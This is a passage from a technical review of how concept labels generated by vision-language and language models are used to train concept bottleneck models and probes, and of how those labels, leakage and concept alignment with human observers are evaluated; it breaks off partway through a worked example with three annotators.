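- Recall is 16/20 = 0.8 for "present" and 92/92 = 1 for "absent", an average of 0.90.

The measured values were 0.97 and 0.90. A detector that could distinguish all 112 concepts unaided might achieve the same scores, but Grounding DINO did not show this ability on the other two datasets.

A test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives another reason for doubt. It compared OWLv2, a detector that also accepts phrases, with GPT-4o, a VLM that answers questions. GPT-4o first turned human-written captions of photographs into 236 pairs of phrases. The phrases in each pair, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", name the same things, but only one is true of the photograph. OWLv2 and GPT-4o then judged each phrase from the photograph alone.

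| | GPT-4o | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| True phrases accepted | 89.4% | 99.6% |
| False phrases accepted | 19.5% | 97.0% |
| True phrase scored above the false one | 82.6% | 53.8% |
| The same, for activities and events only | 86.0% | 48.0% |

OWLv2 accepted almost any phrase about the dog and the frisbee if both were in the image, whatever the dog was doing. GPT-4o distinguished the phrases much better, although it may have had an advantage because it had written them. Its lowest score was 70.5%, for interactions between people and objects.

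The score of 0.97 is weak evidence that a project could give Grounding DINO a list of bird concepts and trust its labels. Detectors probably do better on colours than on actions, but one that accepted most of CUB's six wing colours whenever it found a wing would have low precision.

All of these labelling models date from 2024 or earlier. Current VLMs may label much more accurately, and Debole and colleagues expected larger models to do better, though they would need more computing power. But a hint in the question would inflate a newer model's scores just as much.

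### Right answers from wrong concepts

Debole and colleagues next trained a CBM on each kind of label and compared these models with one trained on the human labels. The table lists the F1 score for the final answer, followed by a score for how well the predicted concepts match the human labels.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d: answer, concepts | CelebA: answer, concepts | CUB: answer, concepts |
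|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | People or drawing program | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| "Naïve" CBM | LLaVA | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |

Label-free CBM identified birds almost as well as the ordinary CBM (0.68 compared with 0.69), but its concepts matched the human labels far less well. On CelebA, all four models with machine labels gave answers at least as good as the ordinary CBM's, but their concepts were worse.

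The concept scores are puzzling if they are AUCs averaged over the concepts, as Debole and colleagues describe them. An AUC of 0.25 would mean that a photograph with a concept scores below one without it three times out of four, so reversing every score would give a respectable 0.75. A few concepts could plausibly end up reversed, but not most of them.

The AUCs of the raw labels are also inconsistent with the reported recall. For yes-or-no labels, the AUC equals the macro-averaged recall, because the curve has only one point between its two ends. LLaVA's recall was 0.67 on CelebA and 0.66 on CUB, but its labels' reported AUCs are 0.54 and 0.74. Differences in the images used might explain part of the gap.

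One possible explanation is that the score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would then score about the share of images that have the concept, which averages 5/42 = 0.12 on Shapes3d, so values below 0.5 would not be surprising. Whatever the cause, the scores should not be compared with the usual 0.5 for guessing or with AUCs from other studies. They can still rank the models within one dataset, and the ordinary CBM comes first on all three datasets.

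On CUB, the networks' pretraining images matter as well as the labels. Every model except LaBo started from a network pretrained to recognise CUB's species, and Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's 0.27 to the lack of this training. Concept scores from a pretrained network can carry information about the species even if the "grey nape" score does not track grey napes.

The shorter list also lowered accuracy. LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM all did better on CUB in their original papers, which used hundreds or thousands of concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that long lists preserve more information about the answer. This fits the experiments where random phrases worked as well as real concepts.

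### How the leakage test works

If a model's concept predictions are poor but its answers are good, the answers must draw on something else. Debole and colleagues designed a test to detect such leakage:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, with the weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the true values of the first concept only.
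3. Train another one on the model's predictions for the same concept.
4. Subtract the F1 score of the classifier with true values from that of the classifier with predicted values.
5. Repeat for the first two concepts, the first three and so on, up to all k.

The weakest concepts should reveal almost nothing about the answer. If the predicted values of "oval face" and "wavy hair" were enough to identify a person's gender, they would have to contain more than those names suggest. The overall measure counts only the positive gaps:

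leakage = (average of max(gap, 0)) / (1 − average F1 with true values)

The denominator is the most that predicted concepts could gain, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a task has three concepts, and the classifiers score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85 with true values and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80 with predicted values. The gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and −0.05, and the last counts as zero. The average gap is 0.183 and the average score with true values is 0.65, so leakage is 0.183 / (1 − 0.65) = 0.52.

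| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Naïve CBM (LLaVA) | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The two models that use CLIP's graded scores leaked most on Shapes3d. This leakage let Label-free CBM find the red pill with an F1 of 0.96 even though its concepts matched the true ones badly.

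LLaVA's labels produced the most leakage on CelebA. A likely reason is that the questions about features such as lipstick or a goatee included the person's gender, which is the class to be predicted. LLaVA's labels could then follow the stated gender rather than the face, and a CBM trained on them would learn to predict gender in place of each of the 39 concepts. This is probably not the only cause, because VLG-CBM reached 0.92 without those questions.

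Human labels did not prevent leakage. The ordinary CBM's leakage score on CelebA was 0.41, nearly the same as LaBo's. Its leakage was concentrated in a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald", while LaBo leaked a little through every concept. The leakage is probably due in part to gaps in the concept list. With all 39 concepts, every model's predicted values identified gender better than the true values did, so the photographs contain evidence about gender that the list leaves out.

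The low values on CUB are weak evidence that the models leak little. Debole and colleagues warn that a model that answers badly cannot beat the classifier with true values, so the test records little or no leakage. For example, VLG-CBM got 0.06 on Shapes3d, where its answers scored only 0.52. On CUB, a classifier with all the true values can also identify nearly every bird, so a positive gap can hardly appear. Label-free CBM could therefore get its 0.01 even if its answers contained a great deal of hidden information about the species.

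Another measure, disentanglement, does not depend on the answer. For each predicted concept i, the researchers estimated how useful it is for predicting each of the k true concepts and converted those values into shares P that add up to 1. The disentanglement of concept i is

D = 1 + Σ P_ij log_k P_ij.

D is 1 if a predicted concept carries information about only one true concept and 0 if it carries equal information about all of them. The ordinary CBM averaged 0.74 on CelebA, equivalent to each predicted concept's information being spread evenly over two or three of the 39 true concepts. Label-free CBM averaged 0.29, equivalent to an even spread over 13 or 14 concepts, and VLG-CBM averaged 0.21, equivalent to about 18. In the models that use CLIP, "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were the most entangled. A reader who sees "goatee" in an explanation from such a model learns little about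 whether the person has one.

Real concepts are also correlated (people with goatees are seldom labelled "no beard", for example), so a perfect model would not necessarily score 1. The ordinary CBM still did best on every dataset by a further measure, which compares the predicted concepts with the correlations among the true ones. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) responds to these shortcomings with a hybrid model that adds a small number of human labels to a VLM.

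### Labelling a species instead of a photograph

CUB's reference labels apply to whole species, so a language model can also label each species without judging individual photographs. This method can give very different results from those of Debole and colleagues, even on the same 112 concepts, because both the scoring and the pattern of errors change.

Take a species with 20 concepts in the reference labels, and suppose that a language model also lists 20, of which 8 are the same. It has missed 12 concepts and added 12 wrong ones. The same set of labels then supports at least three figures for agreement:

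| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all concepts | 88 of 112 | 79% |
| Overlap among concepts that either source marks present | 8 of 32 | 25% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.786 − 0.707) / (1 − 0.707) | 0.27 |

As with the dermatologists' labels in SkinCon, the first figure is high mainly because both sources leave most concepts unmarked.

Task accuracy can stay high even if the overlap is low. Suppose the language model wrongly lists "blue crown" as a feature of one albatross species. Every photograph of that species then gets the same wrong label. The extractor learns to predict "blue crown" from whatever distinguishes the albatross, and the final layer learns to treat "blue crown" as evidence for that species. The model identifies the bird correctly, but its explanation cites a feature the bird doesn't have.

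The random flips that Park and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on CUB by 24 points at the 20% level. Random flips probably do more damage than errors that repeat across a species, because they give photographs of the same species conflicting labels. Repeated errors lower accuracy only where they make two species harder to tell apart, for instance by giving two sparrow species the same combination of concepts. Species-level labels can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly even when most of them are wrong.

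The problem appears when an ornithologist notices that the model has wrongly assigned "blue crown" to an albatross and sets that concept to zero. The model then loses some of its evidence that the bird is an albatross.

### Concepts that nobody asked about

Checking every image for every concept takes a lot of work when the concept list is long. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a list of 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, which has almost 1.3 million training images, so a complete set of labels would take about 6 billion judgements. The method avoids most of this work by using OWLv2 to check each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's true class. In the main experiments, all other concepts count as absent.

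In the same project, CIFAR-100 classes have around 20 concepts each. If ImageNet classes have a similar number, more than 99% of an image's labels are zeros that no model has checked. A photograph of a dog on a sofa gets a zero for "cushions" because the language model listed cushions under "studio couch" but not under the dog's breed. Similar zeros appeared in the knee x-rays, where nobody had looked for bone spurs in people without osteoarthritis.

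Training on such zeros changes what a concept means. It penalises the extractor for detecting cushions beside the dog and rewards it for detecting them in photographs labelled "studio couch". The extractor does best by predicting "cushions in a photograph whose class is a couch", which requires it to recognise the class first, so the concept still named "cushions" now includes information about the class.

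The alternative is to treat unasked concepts as unknown. The concept loss then adds up only the terms for concepts that the detector was asked about,

L_C = −Σ log p(c_j | x), over the asked concepts j,

so the extractor receives neither penalty nor reward for the cushions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares models trained in both ways on ImageNet, with the same list and settings.

| Unasked concepts in training | Accuracy | Accuracy with the image's unasked concepts removed |
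|---|---|---|
| Recorded as absent | 81.91% | 86.46% |
| Treated as unknown | 81.44% | 80.86% |

Treating unasked concepts as unknown changed accuracy by less than half a point, but the model that did so detected an average of 106 more of these concepts per image.

The last column is only a diagnostic, because removing an image's unasked concepts requires knowing its true class, which determines the questions asked. The removal therefore reveals information about the class, and this raised the accuracy of the model trained on zeros by 4.6 points. The other model lost 0.6 points despite this information, and 31% of its predictions changed, so its predictions had depended on concepts outside the true class's list.

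People then checked 453 concept-image pairs from 151 images. They found the concept in 90.7% of the pairs that OWLv2 had labelled "present". They also found it in 72.9% of the sampled pairs where the detector had not been queried for the concept but the concept's activation was high, so labelling those concepts absent would usually have been wrong. If the same share held for the 106 extra detections, about 77 concepts per image would be visible but labelled absent.

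The audit sampled only unasked concepts with high activations, so it does not measure the error rate for all unasked concepts. Most of the 4,751 concepts are absent from any one photograph. The incorrect zero labels matter because they fall on concepts common across classes, such as furniture, backgrounds and body parts, which a reader would expect the model to recognise everywhere.

The same labels can also make simulated corrections look better than they are. In one experiment, raising the scores of the concepts that OWLv2 had labelled "present" increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, so the gain depends on raising the right concepts. But every "present" label came from a question about the true class, and raising those scores alone pushes the model towards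 that class. A person correcting the dog photograph would also mark the cushions, which might push the model towards "studio couch".

Treating unchecked concepts as unknown can also leave the extractor with too few examples of absent concepts. If the detector checks for "cushions" only in photographs of couches, and nearly always finds them, training rarely penalises the extractor for predicting cushions. That may be why 27% of the highly activated concepts in the audit were not in the image. Checking images for a random sample of other classes' concepts would supply some of the missing examples, but only if the labeller could reliably detect absence. OWLv2 accepted 97% of the false phrases in the test with the dog and the frisbee.

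## Text labels from language models

Labelling text takes longer than labelling photographs because an annotator may have to read the whole passage to judge one concept. The passage may also have no information about that concept. For example, an annotator can't tell whether a restaurant was quiet from a review that never mentions noise.

CEBaB, published in 2022, is a collection of restaurant reviews in which crowd workers labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown. The task is to predict a rating from 1 to 5. The "unknown" label distinguishes reviews that don't mention noise from those that complain about it. By contrast, in the knee x-rays and the chest x-ray reports, a zero could mean either that a sign was absent or that nobody had recorded it.

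### Extending human labels with ChatGPT

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to give 3,000 Yelp restaurant reviews the same kind of labels. In each prompt, they asked ChatGPT how a review described one concept and told it to choose "positive", "negative" or "unknown". The prompt began with three randomly chosen examples with human labels, one for each answer.

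They did the same with film reviews from IMDB, a film website. Two master's students labelled 200 reviews for four concepts, and a third person settled their disagreements. ChatGPT then labelled another 3,000.

To measure ChatGPT's accuracy, Tan and colleagues also had it label the reviews that people had already labelled. The last column, calculated from their label counts, shows the accuracy of giving every review the concept's most common label.

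| Concept | ChatGPT | Most common label every time |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | 40.8% |
| Service | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| Noise | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Acting | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| Storyline | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Emotional arousal | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Cinematography | 66.5% | 59.0% |

Answering "unknown" for noise in every review would have been slightly more accurate than ChatGPT's noise labels, even though they look as good as its labels for food. Always answering "unknown" is wrong only for reviews that mention noise, so ChatGPT must have made at least as many mistakes on noise as there are such reviews. Its noise labels may still be useful, since always answering "unknown" would never identify a complaint.

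The two students matched each other's labels with an F1 of 85.7%, so ChatGPT probably did worse on films than a second student would have. Tan and colleagues give no agreement figure for CEBaB's crowd workers. ChatGPT got 22% of the food labels "wrong", but two people might also disagree about some of those.

In one example, a customer review calls a bakery clean and spacious but warns of long weekend queues. ChatGPT labelled the waiting area as positive, presumably because of "spacious". A person changed the label to unknown because the review never mentions a waiting area. The language models that labelled biomedical abstracts also made the mistake of inferring more than the passage supported.

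ChatGPT also suggested new concepts, such as price and waiting time for restaurants and soundtrack for films. Tan and colleagues dropped three that reviews rarely mention, including Wi-Fi, which was labelled "unknown" in 99.4% of the restaurant reviews. The accuracies above do not cover the new concepts, because nobody had labelled them by hand.

### Training with the noisy labels

Tan and colleagues used a technique called MixUp to make the model less sensitive to ChatGPT's mistakes. It pairs each review with a random partner from the combined pool of human-labelled and machine-labelled reviews and trains the model on a blend of the two. If z is a network's internal representation of a review, c its concept labels and y its rating, the blend of reviews i and j is

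ẑ = λz_i + (1 − λ)z_j, ĉ = λc_i + (1 − λ)c_j, ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j,

where λ is a random weight between 0.5 and 1.

If a human-labelled review with positive food (1) is blended with a machine-labelled review with negative food (0) at λ = 0.8, the model has to predict 0.8 for the blend. If ChatGPT's label was wrong, the target is off by only 0.2, whereas using the machine-labelled review alone would have given the model a completely wrong target. But each machine-labelled review is also the main one in a pair, and the best setting gave the human-labelled and machine-labelled groups equal weight in the loss. MixUp therefore reduces the effect of wrong labels but doesn't identify or remove them.

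The table shows the results for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four networks tested. Each cell gives task accuracy, followed by concept accuracy for the CBMs.

| Model and training data | CEBaB | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, human-labelled reviews | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| CBM, human-labelled reviews | 71.0%, 96.1% | 82.3%, 86.7% |
| Ordinary network, all reviews | 73.1% | 99.1% |
| CBM, all reviews | 69.9%, 91.5% | 98.5%, 94.0% |
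| CBM, all reviews with MixUp | 72.9%, 96.3% | 99.7%, 96.4% |

CEBaB already had 1,755 human-labelled reviews for training. Adding ChatGPT's labels without MixUp lowered both accuracies, and MixUp more than made up the loss.

The gain was much larger on the film reviews, mostly because training included 1,000 more reviews with known answers, not because of ChatGPT's concept labels. Only 100 human-labelled reviews were available for training, and the CBM's task accuracy rose by 16 points when it also trained on the machine-labelled reviews. The ordinary network, which uses no concept labels, gained 15 points from the same reviews.

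The 96.4% concept accuracy on film reviews also calls for caution. Only 50 test reviews had human labels, while ChatGPT had labelled another 1,000. If the score combines both sets, it mainly measures how well the model reproduces ChatGPT's labels, which matched the human labels only 60 to 73% of the time.

### Rating a label that someone else has chosen

When no human labels exist for comparison, a researcher can show people the machine's labels and ask whether they seem right.

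In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop classifiers from learning shortcuts, such as treating any review about food as positive. They had GPT-4o assign one concept to each Yelp or IMDB review and then merge similar concepts into a shorter list. Seven people rated the plausibility of these labels for ten items from each dataset. The mean rating out of 5 was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB.

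A high rating shows that people accept a label, but not that they would have chosen it. If a review covers food, service and price, a rater could reasonably give either "food" or "service" 5 out of 5. Two annotators working independently might choose different concepts, which would show that the instructions allow more than one label. Seeing a label first can also influence a rater's judgement. SkinCon's dermatologists accepted nearly every label they were shown but agreed less often when they labelled photographs from scratch.

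The means also don't show how many labels were bad. A mean of 3.81 could come from labels that all seemed fairly plausible, or from 70% rated 5 and 30% rated 1. With ten items per dataset, even an exact count of bad labels would give only a rough estimate of the error rate.

Ratings of single labels can also miss a bias that affects the whole dataset. Kocak and colleagues report that most IMDB reviews that GPT-4o labelled "humor" were positive, and they attribute this to a real link between humour and positive emotion. But GPT-4o may also be more likely to label a funny review "humor" if it is favourable and, for example, "criticism" if it is scathing. Each label would then seem plausible on its own, but the "humor" labels would partly reflect the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to predict.

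### Labelling without seeing the machine's answer

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, included a stricter check. The texts were reasoning traces, the step-by-step explanations that a language model writes before its answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, and an automatic pipeline sorted the wrong answers into three categories:

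- Overthinking: the model got the question right in at least 6 of its 10 attempts, but this attempt was wrong and longer than 200 tokens (pieces of words).
- Knowledge deficit: the trace contains false medical facts.
- Reasoning break: the facts are mostly right, but the logic connecting them is wrong.

A simple rule assigned the first category. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, chose between the other two or answered "unclear". Liu then trained probes to detect the categories in Llama's activations.

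Two fourth-year medical students labelled 500 traces without seeing the automatic labels or each other's answers. Their kappa was 0.61. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, also checked Haiku's labels.

| Category | Students agreed with the pipeline | Opus agreed with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 94% | not reported |
| Knowledge deficit | 82% | 88.1% |
| Reasoning break | 71% | 44.1% |

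Opus accepted most of Haiku's knowledge-deficit labels but fewer than half of its reasoning-break labels, a problem that an overall average would hide. If the traces were split evenly between the two categories, Opus would agree with Haiku on 66% of them and chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32, close to the 0.30 that Liu reports.

In a smaller comparison of 100 traces, Opus and Claude Sonnet each changed about 56% of Haiku's "reasoning break" labels to "knowledge deficit". A trace can easily contain both a false fact and a bad inference, and the prompt asked for the "primary" failure without explaining how to choose it. Opus and Sonnet may have given more weight to false facts than Haiku did.

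The students mostly agreed with Haiku on reasoning breaks, so a project that used only Opus as its checker would have judged these labels much more harshly. A larger model's opinion doesn't establish which labels are correct, and the students' labels are better evidence of what a medically trained reader would see. Liu deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary traces may be higher.

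The 94% for overthinking is hard to interpret. The category depends on how the model did in its other nine attempts, but the students saw only one response, with the question, the correct answer and the definitions. It is unclear how they could tell from a single response that the model usually got the question right.

Liu also tested how label noise affects the probes by randomly flipping 37% of the labels for the two disputed categories. Accuracy across all three categories fell from 50.5% to 47.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Like the flipped bird labels, these were flipped at random, whereas Opus and Sonnet mostly moved traces in one direction. Liu acknowledges that real disagreement may be more systematic than the simulation.

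### Writing the definition first

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) put more work into the definitions before labelling at scale. They wanted probes for the abstract concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, they drafted a definition and had GPT-4o write examples without showing it the definition. The researchers then labelled the examples separately, using both the draft and their own intuition. They added any feature they had relied on that the draft left out, and removed features that didn't matter. They reached the final definition after two or three rounds.

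Ambition, for example, was defined as a character's desire to achieve a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage. This definition excludes a character who hopes to win the lottery, whom an annotator given only the word might have counted as ambitious.

GPT-4o then wrote pairs of examples modelled on sentences from old books. The two texts in a pair had a similar structure, but only one showed the concept. In one original sentence, used for the concept "ambition", a woman firmly says she wants some girls to understand something. In the positive version, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and in the negative version, Sarah needs her followers to see a post. The researchers removed examples that named the concept, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word itself.

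Because GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions, the researchers gave it the definition again in a separate prompt and had it label every example. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. This left 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept.

To check GPT-4o's labels, four people labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, marking uncertain cases as "borderline". Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for both concepts. If each concept appears in about half of the examples and the annotators err independently, the formula κ = (1 − 2e)² from the skin-lesion study gives an error rate of about 7% per annotator. The same formula gave error rates of 16% to 20% for specialists judging streaks, atypical networks and veils.

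The definitions probably account for part of this agreement. But GPT-4o had also written the texts to be clear examples or counterexamples, whereas skin lesions can be ambiguous.

The researchers then removed the examples people had found hardest. They kept an example if all four annotators agreed and at most one marked it borderline, or if three agreed and nobody was unsure except possibly the dissenter. GPT-4o's accuracy on the remaining examples was 98% for ambition and 93% for envy.

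| | Ambition | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that people labelled | 397 | 500 |
| Examples kept for the test | 360 | 471 |
| GPT-4o's accuracy on those | 98% | 93% |
| Accuracy on all examples, if GPT-4o got half of the rest right | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy on all examples, if it got all of the rest wrong | 89% | 88% |

The last two rows are calculated rather than measured. They show that removing unclear cases could have raised the scores by several points. Removing them makes sense when testing whether GPT-4o applies a definition correctly in cases where people agree on the answer. But GPT-4o also labelled the unclear examples in the full dataset, and the probes trained on those labels too.

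Abdelwahab and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy on the human-labelled examples exceeded 90%. The scores therefore partly reflect that adjustment, and new examples would be a fairer test. For investigation and democracy, where accuracy was 92%, only one person labelled the examples, so it is unknown whether a second would have agreed.

Some examples seem to stretch the definitions. One text in the ambition dataset describes a startup founder as an innovator who had been pioneering technology for global events. It is labelled as showing ambition, although it describes an achievement and the definition requires a desire. A probe trained on many such examples could learn to detect business success.

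### Labelling a training corpus

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest labelling project of this kind, which covers the text used to train Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B is a language model from the company Guide Labs whose predictions pass through a layer of concepts. Training it required concept labels for 1.5 trillion tokens. Existing concept lists were too narrow or consisted of single words, so the company generated its own list from the text.

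The process has three stages:

1. A language model, Mistral Small, read 6.6 million documents in 44 million short chunks and wrote about 10 to 15 free-form tags for each. Its tags for a passage about an anime fishing trip included "fiction", "lighthearted" and "fishing techniques". This produced 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped tags with similar embeddings into 80,000 clusters. Mistral Small scored how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. It then wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
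3. A much smaller model learned from 2.3 million of the chunks to assign the concepts directly, and then labelled the whole corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. The researchers wrote about 126 of them, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. The other 33,606 or so come from tags on real text, not from class names as in Label-free CBM and LaBo. Mistral Small therefore had to find something like each of these concepts in the documents before it could enter the list. The list also reflects those documents, and 38% of the concepts belong to science.

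Mistral Small may have missed some concepts in a text, so an unassigned concept does not count as absent. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the small model with a loss designed for data that contains confirmed positives but no confirmed negatives. This addresses a problem that also arose in ImageNet, where concepts nobody had asked about counted as absent, such as cushions in a picture of a dog on a sofa.

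A language model checked the labels by rating how relevant each one was to its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The concepts derived from Mistral Small's tags averaged 3.50, and 98% of the ratings were at least 2, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. The small model's own labels averaged 2.94 on new chunks, and Steerling-8B trained on labels of this kind. People who rated a sample of 50 chunks in the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model's.

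These checks cover millions of labels, far more than any human study could, but they have the same weakness as the plausibility ratings in *CURE*, because the judge sees the proposed label first. They also cannot detect concepts missing from the labels.

### Who names a concept better

A language model can give a convincing name to a cluster of tags that have nothing meaningful in common. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. The evidence for each concept was a list of words that are unusually common in the chunks labelled with it. They ranked the words by

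lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

the share of the concept's chunks that contain word w, divided by the share of all chunks that contain it. If "lure" appears in 3% of the chunks labelled "fishing" and 0.01% of all chunks (invented figures), its lift is 300.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts without the machine-generated names. They named each list themselves and rated how clearly its words pointed to one recognisable concept. They rated the words recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

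The second phase covered only 34 of the concepts. Eight people rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from. For each list, they saw the machine-generated name, usually two names that people had written in the first phase, and the names of two other concepts as distractors. Nobody rated a name they had written.

| Name | Mean rating out of 5 | Ratings |
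|---|---|---|
| Machine's name | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human name | 3.50 | 402 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Name of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

A machine-written name outscored a human-written one with a probability of 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The distractors make this a much stronger test than rating a single label. Their names came from the same list of concepts, so raters could not go by fluency alone and had to judge whether each name fitted the words.

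The comparison with people is less decisive. The people who wrote names had seen only the word list, while Mistral Small had seen 50 to 100 of the tags behind the concept. Raters may also have preferred its tidier wording to people's quickly written phrases. The 34 concepts make up about 0.1% of the list, so the study supports the naming method in general but provides little evidence about any particular name.

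Labels can also be wrong even when the name is good. If 30% of the chunks labelled "fishing" were about unrelated subjects, their words would be scattered across many topics, so "lure" and "bait" would still top the list and people would still approve of the name. Detecting such errors would require people to label a sample of chunks without seeing the machine's labels, as the medical students did.

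Besides the named concepts, Steerling-8B uses a much larger set of unnamed ones that it learns during training, and a remainder that carries whatever neither set captures. The model can calculate exactly how much each part contributed to a predicted word, but the unnamed concepts and the remainder have no labels to explain what their contributions mean.

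## Why shared labels cannot guarantee one observer's concepts

People can agree on a name for a concept and still apply it differently. Two dermatologists may both look for "irregular pigment" but disagree about a lesion because only one counts slight unevenness as irregular. A model that learns from one set of labels cannot match both. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, start from such differences and work out mathematically what one particular person, the observer, needs to understand a model's concepts.

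### The name transfer game

Their account has three sets of variables:

- G contains the factors that generate the input. For a photograph of a lesion, these include the pigment in the skin, the lighting and the camera's distance.
- H contains the observer's concepts, the properties that this person notices and has names for, such as "irregular pigment".
- M contains the model's concepts, the values that the extractor computes from the photograph.

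G and H can differ greatly. The biological processes that make an apple look ripe belong to G, but few people have concepts for them, while nearly everyone has the concept "red". H also varies between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the surface layer of a tissue), which means nothing to most patients. Observers understand their own concepts by definition, so the important relation is between M and H.

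Marconato and colleagues describe this relation through a name transfer game. The observer has a knob for each concept in H and a display of the values in M. Turning the "veil" knob adds a veil to the lesion and changes nothing else. If one value then changes in a way the observer can follow, the observer can name it "veil". When a model learns from labels, the labels supply the names, so nobody has to play the game, but observers should still be able to match the model's concepts to their own.

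A model is aligned with the observer if each concept in its explanations has the form

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) picks out one of the observer's concepts, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is the rule that turns the observer's concept into the model's value. Two conditions apply:

- No mixing: while the matching concept in H stays fixed, M_j does not respond to changes in anything else.
- Monotonicity: as the matching concept increases, the average value of M_j either always rises or always falls.

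A veil score that also rises with the lesion's redness breaks the no-mixing condition. A score of 0.2 for no veil, 0.9 for a faint veil and 0.4 for a dense one depends only on the veil, but it breaks monotonicity because it drops from faint to dense, which few observers would expect. Rescaling a score does not prevent alignment, so a model that represents temperature in Fahrenheit can be aligned with someone who thinks in Celsius.

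Matching names to a model's concepts is much harder without alignment. If an aligned model has ten yes-or-no concepts, an observer can identify them by changing each variable once. If the model scrambles the ten concepts together, the observer may need to see all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, even if the scrambling loses no information.

The game becomes more complicated when the observer's concepts affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so an observer who turns the temperature knob expects the model's colour value to change too. In an aligned model it does, because the metal has changed colour. But when a person corrects the temperature value by hand, they also have to correct the colour value, because an ordinary CBM computes each concept separately from the input.

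### What "guarantee" means

Marconato and colleagues consider two ways to avoid asking the observer for labels. Crowd workers can share the effort, but not when the task needs expertise. Online sources and language models can also supply labels, but a necessary concept may be missing, and one name may mix several meanings. Labels of this kind, they conclude, "cannot guarantee alignment to a specific human observer". They do not prove this formally, but it follows from the rest of their account:

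1. An explanation informs the observer only if the names in it have the same meaning for the observer as in the model.
2. People differ in which concepts they have and in what they mean by a shared name.
3. Training on labels ties the model's concepts to the meanings that the labellers used.
4. Crowd workers and language models produce their labels without consulting the observer.
5. Two observers who mean different things by "irregular pigment" would therefore get the same labels and the same model, which cannot match both.

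A guarantee would have to hold for every possible observer, so one observer who means something different by a word is enough to refute it. This argument does not show that a mismatch is likely. If nearly everyone meant the same thing by a word, shared labels for it would suit nearly everyone.

Psychological evidence supports the second step. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. The estimate does not show how often people with different variants would label the same photograph differently.

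### Three annotators with different cut-offs

Suppose we could measure how uneven a lesion's pigment is on a scale from 0 to 1, and that lesions are spread evenly over the scale. Annotator A calls the pigment irregular above 0.3, B above 0.5 and C above 0.7, and none of them makes mistakes. The observer's cut-off is 0.7.

| Unevenness | A | B | C | Majority label | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
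| Below 0.3 | regular | regular | regular | regular | regular |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | irregular | regular | regular | regular | regular |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | irregular | irregular | regular | irregular | regular |
| Above 0.7 | irregular | irregular | irregular | irregular | irregular |

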